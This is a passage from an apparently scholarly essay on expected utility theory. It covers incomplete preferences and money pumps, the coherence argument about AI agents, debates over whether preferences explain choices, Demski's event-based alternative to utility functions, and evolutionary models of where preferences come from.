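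Separability requires an agent's choices to depend only on the options it still has. Suppose two women each have a wedding album. One got hers yesterday in exchange for an egg and a dollar, and the other found hers in an attic. A trader offers each of them an egg for her album. Under Thornley's policy, only the woman who found hers in the attic may accept, even though both have exactly the same options. Gustafsson can reasonably object that the first woman's egg and dollar are gone whatever she does now. But the coherence argument is a prediction about how capable agents will behave, so it also needs the premise that they will ignore options they have turned down. Thornley sees no reason to expect this, since an agent that considers its past choices can avoid the money pump without acting against any of its preferences. His policy does require the agent to remember those choices, but that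 seems a modest demand on a capable agent.

### Representing gaps with several utility functions

No single utility function represents the woman's preferences, but a set of utility functions can. She prefers one option to another exactly when every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. Here two functions are enough:

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Egg and dollar (A+) | 11 | 6 |
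| Egg (A) | 10 | 5 |
| Album (B) | 5 | 10 |

Both functions rank A+ above A. They disagree about whether the album is better than either, so she has a gap there.

This works for preferences under uncertainty too. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) removes completeness from a standard set of axioms and shows that a convex set of functions represents any preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. In the general result, an outcome's value can depend on the state of the world. Nau had to strengthen another axiom to get a set in which each member pairs an ordinary probability function with an ordinary utility function.

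Uncertainty also makes it harder to say how an agent with gaps should choose. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. The left-hand box now holds the dollar and one of the two items, and the right-hand box holds the other item. However the coin landed, the woman would have no preference between the boxes if she could see inside, so one might conclude that she may take either.

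Francis and Gustafsson disagree in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025). They argue that she must prefer the left-hand box because it gives her the same chances of better things. Both boxes offer an even chance of the egg or the album, but the left-hand box adds a dollar to whichever she gets. The set of utility functions supports their answer. If the dollar also adds 1 to the album's utility, both functions give the left-hand box 8.5 and the right-hand box 7.5. She can therefore prefer the left-hand box without ranking the egg against the album.

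This doesn't settle every such case. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* presents another puzzle about choice under uncertainty, about a character who loves marbles and matchsticks in very different ways. Lederman asks whether the puzzle shows that rational preferences must be complete, and develops a new theory of how agents with incomplete preferences should choose.

### Committees that veto and committees that bargain

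*Why Subagents?* (2019), by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, treats an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee that makes changes only by unanimous agreement. Each utility function in the set belongs to one member. Suppose one member likes pepperoni on a pizza and the other likes mushrooms. The committee will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both together. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms, or the reverse, because one member would veto it. No trader can pump money out of this committee, since it accepts only swaps that leave each member at least as well off.

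Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that don't contain cycles. He thought financial markets were a real example. Traders accept deals that don't make them worse off, and the deals the market as a whole accepts depend on how wealth is spread among the traders. Two markets with the same prices can therefore respond differently to the same offer, so the market has no utility function over what an outsider can see.

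A committee with vetoes can still miss out on gains. Suppose it has A, and a trader offers B for A and then A+ for B. The committee refuses B, so it never gets A+. Thornley raised this problem, and *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* contains a similar point. The character who defends utility maximisation concedes that a system may have no utility function even though nobody can pump money out of it, so he adds the condition that the system doesn't pass up free money.

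Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members of such a committee would do better to sign a contract and merge into a single utility maximiser. In their example, two friends, David and John, share a pizza. David gives mushroom a utility of 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John gives mushroom 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about whether anchovy is better or worse than the other two.

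To put numbers on the contract, imagine that on half of their evenings they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy instead. On the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. They could accept either offer, both or neither:

| What they accept | What they eat | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither offer | Half mushroom, half anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
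| Both offers | Half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Only the anchovy | All anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Only the pepperoni | Half mushroom, half pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If they use their vetoes, John blocks the anchovy and David blocks the pepperoni, so they accept neither offer. Each would be better off if they accepted both, so they have a reason to sign away their vetoes in advance.

This simple bargain doesn't always work. If anchovy evenings were three times as common as mushroom evenings, it would leave David worse off, averaging 2.25 instead of 2.5. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with a probability of one third. They then expect to eat as much anchovy as before, with pepperoni replacing mushroom, and each gains 0.25 on average.

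Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps of this kind have an incentive to complete their preferences. They offer the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. Oddly, the friends ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. The friends may also disagree about which offers are likely, and so might find no contract that both would sign. In practice, a contract might also take more resources to arrange than it gains them.

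Thornley's more basic objection, made in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, is that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way for an agent with gaps to choose, which is to refuse any swap that one of its utility functions ranks lower. This veto rule, not the gap, causes the loss in the pizza example. An agent that compares whole plans can rule out accepting neither offer, because both of its utility functions rank accepting both offers higher. It can then accept both without deciding how anchovy compares with mushroom or pepperoni.

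### Planning ahead without filling the gaps

Sami Petersen developed this idea formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under Petersen's rule, the agent chooses among the plans it now finds acceptable, and may pick any that it didn't consider worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, as long as it foresees its options and its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Versions of the result hold under uncertainty and for several ways of planning ahead. If the proofs are right, the coherence argument's first premise is false, because no single utility function represents these agents' preferences, yet they can avoid choosing dominated options.

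Petersen argues that an agent following the rule still has gaps in its preferences, so it doesn't end up behaving like a utility maximiser. In Petersen's example, a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will go, but only because it has already chosen, and it could just as well have chosen the water. An agent can lose some of this freedom when it meets options it didn't foresee, and Petersen proves a limit on how much.

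Wentworth replied that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent somehow picks a plan. From then on, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Someone who wants to know what the agent will do may not care that it could have picked another plan.

Both of them have a point. In the pizza example, three plans remain once we rule out accepting neither offer, and a utility maximiser could choose any of them. A maximiser that gives David's and John's utilities equal weight accepts both offers. One that gives David more than two thirds of the weight accepts only the anchovy, and one that gives him less than a third accepts only the pepperoni. An observer who sees only the plan can't tell whether the agent is one of these maximisers or has a gap and happened to pick that plan. But the difference could show if the agent faced the same decision again, because an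 agent with a gap might pick another plan.

Doing so can leave both David and John worse off if the weekly results are added together. Suppose the agent accepts only the anchovy one week and only the pepperoni the next. The two weekly averages add up to 4.5 for David and 3.5 for John, whereas accepting both offers in both weeks would have given 5 and 4. The agent has repeated Alice's mistake with the apples and oranges by trading David's satisfaction for John's at different rates in different weeks. To avoid this, it has to plan the two weeks together, and over a long run of such choices its trades must all fit one rate. Its preferences don't determine which rate, so it can pick any that both functions allow.

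The coherence argument is right that an agent making many similar trades, and caring about the totals, will waste something unless its trades fit a consistent exchange rate. It doesn't follow that the agent must have a rate for trades it makes only once, or for things that don't accumulate into a total.

### How much pressure is there to be coherent?

Bales also doubts the argument's second premise, that capable agents won't choose dominated options. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose one director ranks three projects X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The risk of a money pump evidently isn't serious enough to make these companies give up voting.

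A weakness for money pumps harms an agent only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and is in a position to do so. Someone who wants to take advantage of an agent usually has easier methods, such as fraud, threats or knowing more about the stock market, and conforming to expected utility theory does not protect an agent against these.

Becoming fully coherent also has drawbacks. Calculating expected utilities over detailed descriptions of the world takes more computation than any real agent can manage, and effort spent on removing inconsistencies could go into learning about the stock market instead. An AI system with cyclic preferences might not even want to build a coherent successor, because if it prefers C to A, it won't want a successor that pays to swap C for A. Bales judges that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He still thinks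 it plausible that competition and training will push AI systems towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, at least in situations that they meet often and in which others are likely to exploit them.

Katja Grace's weaker claim, in her article for AI Impacts, fits this conclusion well. She argues that incoherence creates pressure towards coherence, and suggests three ways this pressure could work. An agent might notice that its preferences conflict and revise them. Its designers might make it more coherent to help it succeed, or a selection process that favours success might have the same effect. Or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones.

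Grace adds that the pressure depends on what happens inside the agent, so a utility function that fits its behaviour doesn't remove the pressure. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars for less than the original 5-dollar membership offered. Some utility function fits these choices, as one fits any set of choices. But if the program actually wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently in each decision, then the program and anyone who uses it have a reason to change how it decides.

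She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. It can't be overwhelming, since people still choose as Allais described after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She also says it isn't clear that an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform. The agent that pays 3 coins to go round in a circle gets something it prefers at every step.

How much pressure an agent faces to become coherent depends on the kind of incoherence it has. Grace imagines a creature that doesn't care whether it buys a red ball when the price is between ten and fifteen blue balls, and guesses that it would come to value a red ball at exactly twelve. If the creature buys and sells red balls all day, it has a reason to settle on one price, because otherwise it may buy at fifteen and sell at ten. But if it only ever buys one red ball, or remembers the offers it has turned down, it can leave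 the price vague without losing anything.

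## Does expected utility theory explain preferences or assume them?

If Grace's creature settles on a price of exactly twelve blue balls for a red one, a utility function can represent its preferences. We might then use that function to explain why the creature buys a red ball at eleven. Critics of expected utility theory object that explanations of this kind go round in a circle:

1. A representation theorem takes a preference relation as its input.
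2. The theorist constructs the utility function from that relation.
3. On the as-if reading, "tea has more utility for her than water" therefore means only that she prefers tea to water.
4. So her utilities can't explain why she prefers it.

Someone with the preferences in the drinks example chooses tea over an even gamble between coffee and water. If we say she chose tea because its utility is 0.7 and the gamble's is 0.5, we are explaining one of her preferences by citing another, together with the assumption that she obeys the axioms. Tea has a utility of 0.7 only because she finds it as good as a 70% chance of coffee.

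That is still useful, since one answer about tea let us predict many other choices. Thoma describes this as a thin kind of explanation, which shows how a single choice fits into a pattern. The economist Ian Little defended it in 1949 by comparing a person's preferences to a map of England. He argued that the map explains the terrain even though surveyors make it only from the terrain. The comparison also shows the limits of such explanations, because a walker can learn from a map that the hill in front of her belongs to a long ridge, but not how the ridge formed.

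The mentalist reading avoids the circularity. If 0.7 measures how strongly she wants tea, her desire is separate from her choices and can cause them. But the mentalist assumes this desire without explaining it. She may like tea because her grandmother made it for her, or because she grew up in a country where everyone drinks it, and we can't tell which from the axioms.

### Do preferences give the reasons for a choice?

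Many philosophers think decision theory at least explains choices, even if it takes desires for granted. In everyday psychology, a woman drinks from a mug because she wants coffee and believes the mug contains some. Her desire and belief cause the action and make sense of it. In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis described decision theory as a systematic version of this everyday account, in which utilities represent desires and probabilities represent beliefs.

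Thoma argues that utilities can't replace desires, because desires are general and the preferences in decision theory are extremely specific. She imagines that her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each time. He explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. If he models this with two outcomes, "coffee" and "tea", she seems to prefer each to the other. To get consistent preferences, he has to describe the outcomes in much more detail, such as "coffee on a day with no important meeting, when she isn't late and there is enough milk", even though he first explained her choices with only two simple desires.

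A preference between such detailed outcomes explains very little by itself. Thoma gives the example of a child who swaps one picture card of a mythical creature for another. If we ask why and the child answers "because I preferred it", we don't learn whether the new card is prettier, completes a set or wins games, or even whether the child chose it because of its picture or in spite of it.

A mentalist could reply that people must somehow weigh all these details, since they often choose consistently, and that a preference is the result. Thoma answers that the result could just be a choice. In her example, she makes coffee half asleep because she likes it, without forming any attitude to coffee-on-a-day-with-no-meeting. If there were a meeting, the thought of it would stop her. Her choices would fit a utility function, even though no state of her mind corresponded to its values.

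Whether the mentalist reading is true may depend on how people make choices. Thoma cites one theory, from 1987, in which people combine an option's attributes into an overall assessment before choosing. In another, decision field theory, a person's attention shifts between attributes, and she chooses as soon as her running evaluation passes a threshold, perhaps before she has considered everything relevant. The mentalist reading could be true of choices made the first way but not the second. Thoma concludes that even people who want psychological explanations should adopt the as-if reading and use the patterns it reveals as evidence about simpler desires.

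The economist Amartya Sen objected to inferring motives from choices in this way. In "Rational Fools" (1977), he complained that economists give each person a single ranking and expect it to describe her choices, her interests and her view of what she ought to do. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains that this was unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one.

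Sen answers that it depends on why the first boy would have taken the small apple. If he would have done so out of sympathy, because the other boy's pleasure pleases him, he has lost nothing. If he would have done so out of commitment to good manners, he has lost the apple he wanted. On the as-if reading, he has the same preference in both cases. A defender can make the choices consistent by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that taking the small apple politely differs from being left with it. But we only know to add this detail because we already understand manners.

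### Wedgwood's three kinds of preference

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood argues against the neo-Humean view that a rational choice is one that best serves the agent's own preferences, whatever they are. He challenges the mentalist to say which mental state a preference is, considers three candidates, and argues that none of them can support the neo-Humean view.

If preferring one thing to another means liking it more, a person's preferences may not rank her options, because likings conflict even in rational people. A woman might enjoy a friend's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, so she likes seeing him more than staying at home in one way and less in another. We could ask what she likes all things considered, but she would have to reason her way to the answer, and Wedgwood thinks such a conclusion is closer to a choice or a judgement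 than to a liking.

A preference might instead be a **choice**. Wedgwood allows for ties by supposing that an agent first decides which options are eligible and then picks one of them arbitrarily. Suppose someone finds a career in the army and a career in the church both eligible. Now add a third option, the same army career with $500 more in salary. The original army career is no longer eligible, because the better-paid one beats it, but the church still is. She now seems to prefer the church to the original army career, though she didn't before. A utility function can't represent this, since it gives each option one value regardless of what else is available.

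A defender could answer by counting only choices between two options at a time, which removes the reversal. But this person's preferences would then have the same gaps as those of the woman with the egg and the wedding album, so no single utility function could represent them.

The third candidate is a **value judgement**, the belief that one option is better than another. Because beliefs come in degrees, an agent can think that A is probably better than B and still rationally choose B. Suppose she is 51% confident that A is better by 1 point and 49% confident that B is better by 100 points. On average, B is better by 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1 = 48.49 points. We could instead say that she prefers whichever option has the higher expected goodness. These preferences obey axioms such as transitivity and independence, provided that her degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. But then her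 beliefs about what is good guide her choice. Wedgwood concludes that preference and utility are redundant, and that a rational agent maximises expected goodness instead.

This conclusion matters most to people who think goodness is something other than what we want. If a neo-Humean says that "good" just means "what I would want on reflection", then an agent's beliefs about goodness are beliefs about her own desires, and the theory again depends on preferences. Wedgwood accepts that the as-if reading may suit economics, which aims to predict behaviour, and denies only that it can explain what makes a choice rational.

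Wedgwood also doubts that a finite mind can hold all the preferences that the theorems take as input. There is a lottery between coffee and water for every probability from 0 to 1, so an agent who ranks all of them has infinitely many preferences. Defenders reply that a rational agent's actual preferences need only be extendable to a complete ranking without contradiction. But there are often many ways to extend them, so on the as-if reading, someone who has ranked only coffee, tea and water has no single utility function until somebody asks her about lotteries, and she may make up her answers on the spot.

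### Preferences as the product of values

Psychologists have fairly good evidence that people construct many preferences when asked for them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take this as a reason to stop treating preferences as basic. They argue that preferences carry too little information for AI systems learning what people value, because a preference records that one option ranks above another but not why. Concepts such as health, beauty and humour carry more, because they both describe and evaluate a thing.

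Tan and colleagues propose modeling a human decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, and decide. In one of their examples, someone must choose between staying in a democracy where she is at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She first evaluates each country for freedom and, separately, for security. She then commensurates these evaluations, meaning she combines them into a ranking if she can. Finally, she acts on the ranking, which may have gaps.

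The middle stage can work in several ways. If she puts freedom before everything else, she stays. If she first requires a minimum of security and then as much freedom as possible, she leaves, provided her own country falls below the minimum. She may also be unable to compare the two values, in which case she has no preference to reveal, even though she has to live somewhere.

We could put a utility function in the middle stage, with scores for freedom and security as its inputs. It would then produce preferences instead of summarising them. Tan and colleagues object that a utility function assumes people can always trade one value for another. This is a real difficulty in modelling anyone whose values don't trade off. They also object that evaluating an option can take a lot of thought. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, we have to work out what the other person is trying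 to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. This objection seems weaker, because a utility function could use the result of that thought as an input.

The three-stage model explains more than a ranking alone does. If we know that someone chose a film for its humour, we can guess what she will think of a film that nobody has made yet. Tan and colleagues say that expected utility theory describes how to choose actions that satisfy our preferences, and constrains what those preferences can be, but doesn't explain where they come from or should come from. Their own model explains preferences by starting from the values of freedom and security, but it doesn't explain why someone holds those values.

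### Can a theory do without utilities?

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) try to explain where preferences come from by removing utility and reward from the theory of human behaviour. They model a person as a memory, a workspace that holds whatever is currently relevant, and a network that predicts what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word. In this model, people decide by predicting what someone like them would do in a situation like this one, and then doing it. Leibo and colleagues call this pattern completion.

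Suppose Alice's workspace contains the sentences "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples", and she sees an apple and a banana. The network predicts that Alice will eat the apple, so she eats it. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the network predicts that she will eat the banana instead, so she does. She makes both choices without comparing numerical values for apples and bananas.

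Leibo and colleagues think their theory and utility theory are both general enough to fit all the evidence. To show that pattern completion can match utility theory, they imagine giving the network a sentence that says the goal of a game is to maximise some quantity, then asking what the player will do next. A powerful enough network will predict the move that maximises the quantity. Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is still better because it is simpler. A utility theorist has to bring in a utility function from outside the model, and often a different one for each study. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) repeats this criticism and adds that the usual approach assumes an unchanging utility function, which makes it hard to account for changes in people's preferences.

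Leibo and colleagues use musical taste as their main example. Nobody is born preferring sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music to electronic dance music, but someone who grows up with the folk music will have many happy memories of it. When she asks herself what kind of person she is, she concludes that she is someone who likes folk music, and she keeps choosing it. With enough repetition, the preference becomes part of the network itself, and she no longer needs to recall the memories. Here behaviour causes preference, whereas utility theory starts with preferences and derives behaviour from them. They also quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who similarly held that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not mainly the other way round.

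This explains why one person's tastes differ from another's, which a fixed utility function does not. But the theory may still bring in preferences from outside. In the apple example, "Alice likes to eat apples" is one of the inputs. Leibo and colleagues can answer that Alice inferred this from her memories of eating apples. However, they also assume that her network already makes choices reflecting "reasonably sensible and stable preferences", because it has learned from a huge amount of text. A language model gets those preferences from the people who wrote the text, and Alice gets hers from the people around her, who got theirs from other people. The theory can explain how tastes pass from one person to another but not, on its own, how the first people came to have them.

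Pain raises the same problem. Leibo and colleagues accept that some influences on behaviour, such as the pain of picking up a hot coal, aren't social. Most people learn to avoid hot coals without burning themselves, because others warn them. But the warning only makes sense if burns are bad for somebody, and the theory assumes that pain discourages people.

The argument from simplicity is also weaker than it looks. A network that has learned a culture's common sense contains a lot of information about what people want, so leaving out a separate utility function may just mean storing the same information elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues reply, with some force, that utility theorists also need a network like this to represent common sense, and must then add a utility function. But a network that can imitate any maximiser whose goal is described to it can also imitate any other behaviour. So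 to make a testable prediction about Alice, we have to specify what is in her memory, much as a utility theorist has to specify what she values.

### Taking ends as given

Defenders of expected utility theory can accept most of this and deny that it is a criticism. Newtonian mechanics predicts where a planet will be next year from its position and velocity today. It doesn't explain why the planet started where it did, and nobody thinks this refutes it. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts what an agent will do, or prescribes what it should do, given what it wants. Explaining why it wants those things belongs to biology, psychology or history.

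The comparison also helps answer the charge of circularity. Astronomers work out a planet's orbit from some of its positions and then use the orbit to predict others. An observer can likewise work out someone's utilities from some of her choices and predict the rest. An explanation would be circular only if it cited the utilities as the reason for the same choices used to infer them.

But mechanics also has laws for how a planet's position and velocity change, while expected utility theory has no law for how wants change. The defence therefore works best over periods in which wants stay fixed. An economist predicting how a tax will affect coffee sales next month can take people's tastes as given. She can't do that for sales in thirty years, because children who grow up in houses without coffee may never come to like it. Some theorists handle this with a two-speed model, in which evolution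 slowly shapes the preferences that an individual then uses to learn quickly. Leibo and colleagues think such additions make utility theory needlessly complicated. They are still a legitimate way to extend it, and pattern completion seems to need a similar addition to explain why burns hurt.

### What are the preferences about?

Someone who takes preferences as given must still say what the preferences are between. In the drinks example, we listed three outcomes. For an agent that cares about the whole world, a natural suggestion is that each outcome is a complete description of a possible universe.

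The AI researcher Abram Demski argues against this suggestion in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). His target, which he calls reductive utility, combines three claims. An agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, or worlds. Its utility function gives each world a number. That function is computable, meaning that a program given a description of a world can calculate its utility to any desired precision in finite time.

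The first two claims already require a lot of an agent's utility function. If a world is described only in terms of particles, and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to include a way of detecting beauty in arrangements of particles. If the agent later learned that the universe was made of something else, it would need a new function, even if it cared about beauty as much as before.

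Demski's objection to the third claim uses a puzzle about procrastination. You get 10 units of utility if you press a button on any day, and −10 if you never press it. We can write each possible world as an endless string of digits, with a 0 for each day you don't press the button and a 1 for the day you do. A program can look for the 1 and print 10 when it finds it. But if every digit is 0, the program will search forever and never print −10.

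No cleverer program can avoid this. Suppose one correctly prints a number close to −10 for the string of all zeros. It must do so after reading finitely many digits, say a million. If it is then given a string with a million zeros followed by a 1, it reads the same million digits and prints the same answer, but the correct answer is 10. A computable utility function can't depend on the whole of an endless future, and whether the button is never pressed does depend on it. Someone who holds the reductive view might be glad to avoid such puzzles. Demski thinks that wanting the button pressed at some point is a reasonable preference, and that a theory of preference should allow it.

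### Values for events

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who developed it in the 1960s. Savage had kept acts, states of the world and outcomes separate. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory treats all three as propositions, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I take an umbrella", and gives each proposition a probability and a value. Demski calls these propositions events. The value of an event is how good the agent would expect things to be if it happened.

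The values of different events have to fit together. If A and B can't both happen, and at least one of them has a probability above zero, then the value of "A or B" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose you are planning a picnic. There is a 0.2 probability of sunshine, which has a value of 10, and a 0.3 probability of dry but cloudy weather, which has a value of 5. The value of dry weather is then (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 5) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 3.5 / 0.5 = 7. We divide by 0.5, the probability of dry weather, because we are asking how good things would be if the weather were dry.

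We can also divide events further. If sunshine is equally likely to be warm, with a value of 12, or cold, with a value of 8, the average is still 10. Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms assume that we can go on dividing events without end, so we never reach a complete world. The reductive view starts with the values of worlds and calculates the value of dry weather from them. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, no level is more basic than another, and an agent can value dry weather without having a view about every particle in the universe. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about events.

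An agent that values events can also deal with the button. Suppose it initially assigns a 1/2 chance to never pressing the button, a 1/4 chance to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. The value of its situation is then ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. If the first day passes without a press, the chance that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3, and the value falls to about −3.3. After a second day without a press, the chance is 1/5 and the value is −6. The agent can calculate these values without inspecting an endless string. Pressing the button immediately has a value of 10, so the agent does that.

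Demski would like to go beyond Jeffrey and Bolker and use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It lets an agent revise its expectations however it likes, so long as nobody can easily exploit them with a Dutch book. He acknowledges that if delay has some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it would eventually press it.

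None of this explains where the values come from. Bolker's representation theorem also starts with an agent's preferences, in this case between events. Wedgwood's worry about finite minds applies too, because we can divide these events without end, so there are infinitely many of them. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* extends the theory to model how an agent refines its values, but the agent already has utilities for the possibilities it considers.

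### Replies to Demski

In a review published alongside Demski's post, the reviewer agrees that defining preferences over physical worlds is a serious problem but doubts that Jeffrey and Bolker solve it. A full solution would have to specify what language the propositions are in and how an agent should update the propositions' values as it learns. The reviewer also thinks giving up utility functions may be unnecessary. Another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps them and changes how the agent calculates expectations, though it has its own difficulties.

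The reviewer also points out that valuing events doesn't always make the sums possible. Demski's agent could do them only because we gave it convenient probabilities. Suppose instead that someone writes a computer program at random, tossing a coin for each digit, and runs it, and that the button goes down if and when the program stops. We can easily check whether the button has gone down by any given day, but no program can compute the probability that it will ever go down, which is known as Chaitin's constant. If that probability is p, the value of the situation is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, and no program can compute that either.

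Ben Pace, another reviewer, was more enthusiastic. He had held the reductive view and was shocked to see it challenged. He thought the post was an important step towards understanding agents that are part of the world they reason about and have to build their picture of it from experience.

Demski later conceded that he had made the reductive view more extreme than necessary and had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration". He had wanted to argue that beliefs can be about events instead of worlds, that utilities can be too, and that uncomputable preferences seem less strange when utilities are about events. He said most of these insights were Jeffrey's. The example of the random program counts only against the third point, so a person planning a picnic can still value dry weather without first assigning a number to every possible universe.

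## Can natural selection explain where preferences come from?

Expected utility theory takes an agent's preferences as given and does not explain where they come from. For living things, the obvious explanation is natural selection. Animals that liked ripe fruit tended to leave more descendants than animals that liked poisonous berries, so a liking for ripe fruit spread.

People enjoy food and sex for their own sake, and many use contraception. This is puzzling because selection favours traits that increase fitness, which is roughly the number of descendants an animal leaves, so one might expect us to want only descendants. We would then eat because we knew that starving people have no children, and we wouldn't care how food tasted.

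### Why we don't want only offspring

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that wanting only descendants would be best for an agent that understood perfectly how the world works, but no real animal has that understanding. They cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth. The chance depends on factors such as the partner's age and health, and nobody is born knowing any of this. A mutation that makes sex more enjoyable is a much smaller change than one that builds knowledge of these odds into the brain.

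In their model, an animal can eat something or leave it. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The chance of success is p if the animal eats and q if it doesn't. The animal sees an imperfect signal of each chance and turns the signals into estimates. Success has a utility of 1, failure has a utility of 0, and the act of eating has a utility of its own, y, which varies from animal to animal through mutation. The animal maximises expected utility, so it eats when

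y + (its estimate of p) > (its estimate of q).

An animal maximizes its fitness by eating whenever p is greater than q. If it reads its signals correctly, its taste for eating, y, should be 0, because any other value would only distort its choices. If it misreads them, a taste for eating can correct the error. The best y makes the animal indifferent exactly when eating and not eating are, on average, equally good for its fitness.

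In one of their examples, the animal judges p correctly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Going without food always leaves a one-third chance of success, but the animal doesn't know this and relies on a hunch that is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best y turns out to be ⅓. The success rates work out as follows:

| Animal | When it eats | Chance of success |
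|---|---|---|
| Wants only success (y = 0) | p is above its hunch about q | 50% |
| Also likes eating (y = ⅓) | p + ⅓ is above its hunch about q | About 52.5% |
| Wants only success and knows q | p is above ⅓ | About 55.6% |

The taste for eating recovers a little under half of what the animal loses through ignorance. Over many generations, animals with that taste would replace those without it.

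Samuelson and Swinkels allow that selection improves an animal's beliefs to some extent, but they assume that the animal has to use the same rule to interpret every signal, however reliable the signal is. This assumption represents a brain with limited room for built-in knowledge. They estimate that basic grammar, some of which people seem to be born with, would fill a couple of dozen pages, whereas even our rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands. Selection can shape preferences instead: if some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, it can favour the right amount of liking without any animal knowing about vitamin A.

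The strength of a taste therefore needn't match the importance of its object. Courtship matters a great deal for leaving descendants, but an animal that likes sex and knows what leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship as well. A taste can also push an animal further in the direction it already tends to err. Suppose the true advantage of eating is always 0.1 plus half of the animal's estimate. When it estimates an advantage of 0.6, the true figure is 0.4, so it overrates most meals. But when it estimates a disadvantage of 0.1, eating actually has an advantage of 0.05. The animal chooses wrongly only in close cases like this one, where it should eat but doesn't, so the best y is 0.2.

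Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar conclusion for animals that reason perfectly well from what they know. They distinguish facts that stay the same for thousands of generations, such as that fatty food is a good source of energy, from local facts, such as where the prey is today. Selection can fit an animal's tastes to the lasting facts, because animals with better-fitting tastes have left more descendants, but only the individual can observe the local ones.

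An animal born knowing all the lasting facts about its environment could want only offspring and work out how to get them. It wouldn't need to work anything out if it inherited the right response to every possible local situation, but the list of responses would be immense. Rayo and Robson think both cases are unrealistic. They show that an animal can still make the best choice if its utility is fitness plus a term that depends on its own actions and reflects the lasting facts.

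Suppose an animal must decide how many hours to forage. The best number, σ, varies, and foraging for x hours gives a fitness of −(x − σ)². The ancestral record suggests 10 hours, and what the animal can see today suggests 4. If the two sources are equally reliable, the best choice is 7. An animal that wanted only offspring would forage for 4 hours, because it knows nothing of the ancestral record. But if it also dislikes departing from 10 hours, so that its utility is its fitness minus (x − 10)², it maximises −(x − 4)² − (x − 10)², ignoring a constant, and chooses 7. If the ancestral record were three times as reliable as today's evidence, the best choice would be 8.5 hours, and the animal would make it if the extra term had a weight of 3.

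The more reliable the inherited information is relative to what an individual can find out, the stronger the taste should be. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with someone hiking across Baffin Island in northern Canada, who worries more about polar bears than about rivers. They think rivers are the greater danger overall, because the hiker has to cross so many. But the hiker often has good reason to cross a river and rarely has any to approach a bear, so it makes sense to inherit a strong fear of bears and to judge each river on reaching it.

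These models explain contraception fairly well. A taste for sex spread when sex usually carried some chance of children, and it still motivates people who have removed that chance. But the models don't explain why an animal would have a utility function in the first place. Both assume that the animal maximises expected utility, and selection only adjusts what the utility function rewards. Both also take the outcome of evolution to be the best available utility function. Rayo and Robson describe Nature as a designer who picks this function, a metaphor for a long process of trial and error that they do not model.

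### Rewards that help an animal learn

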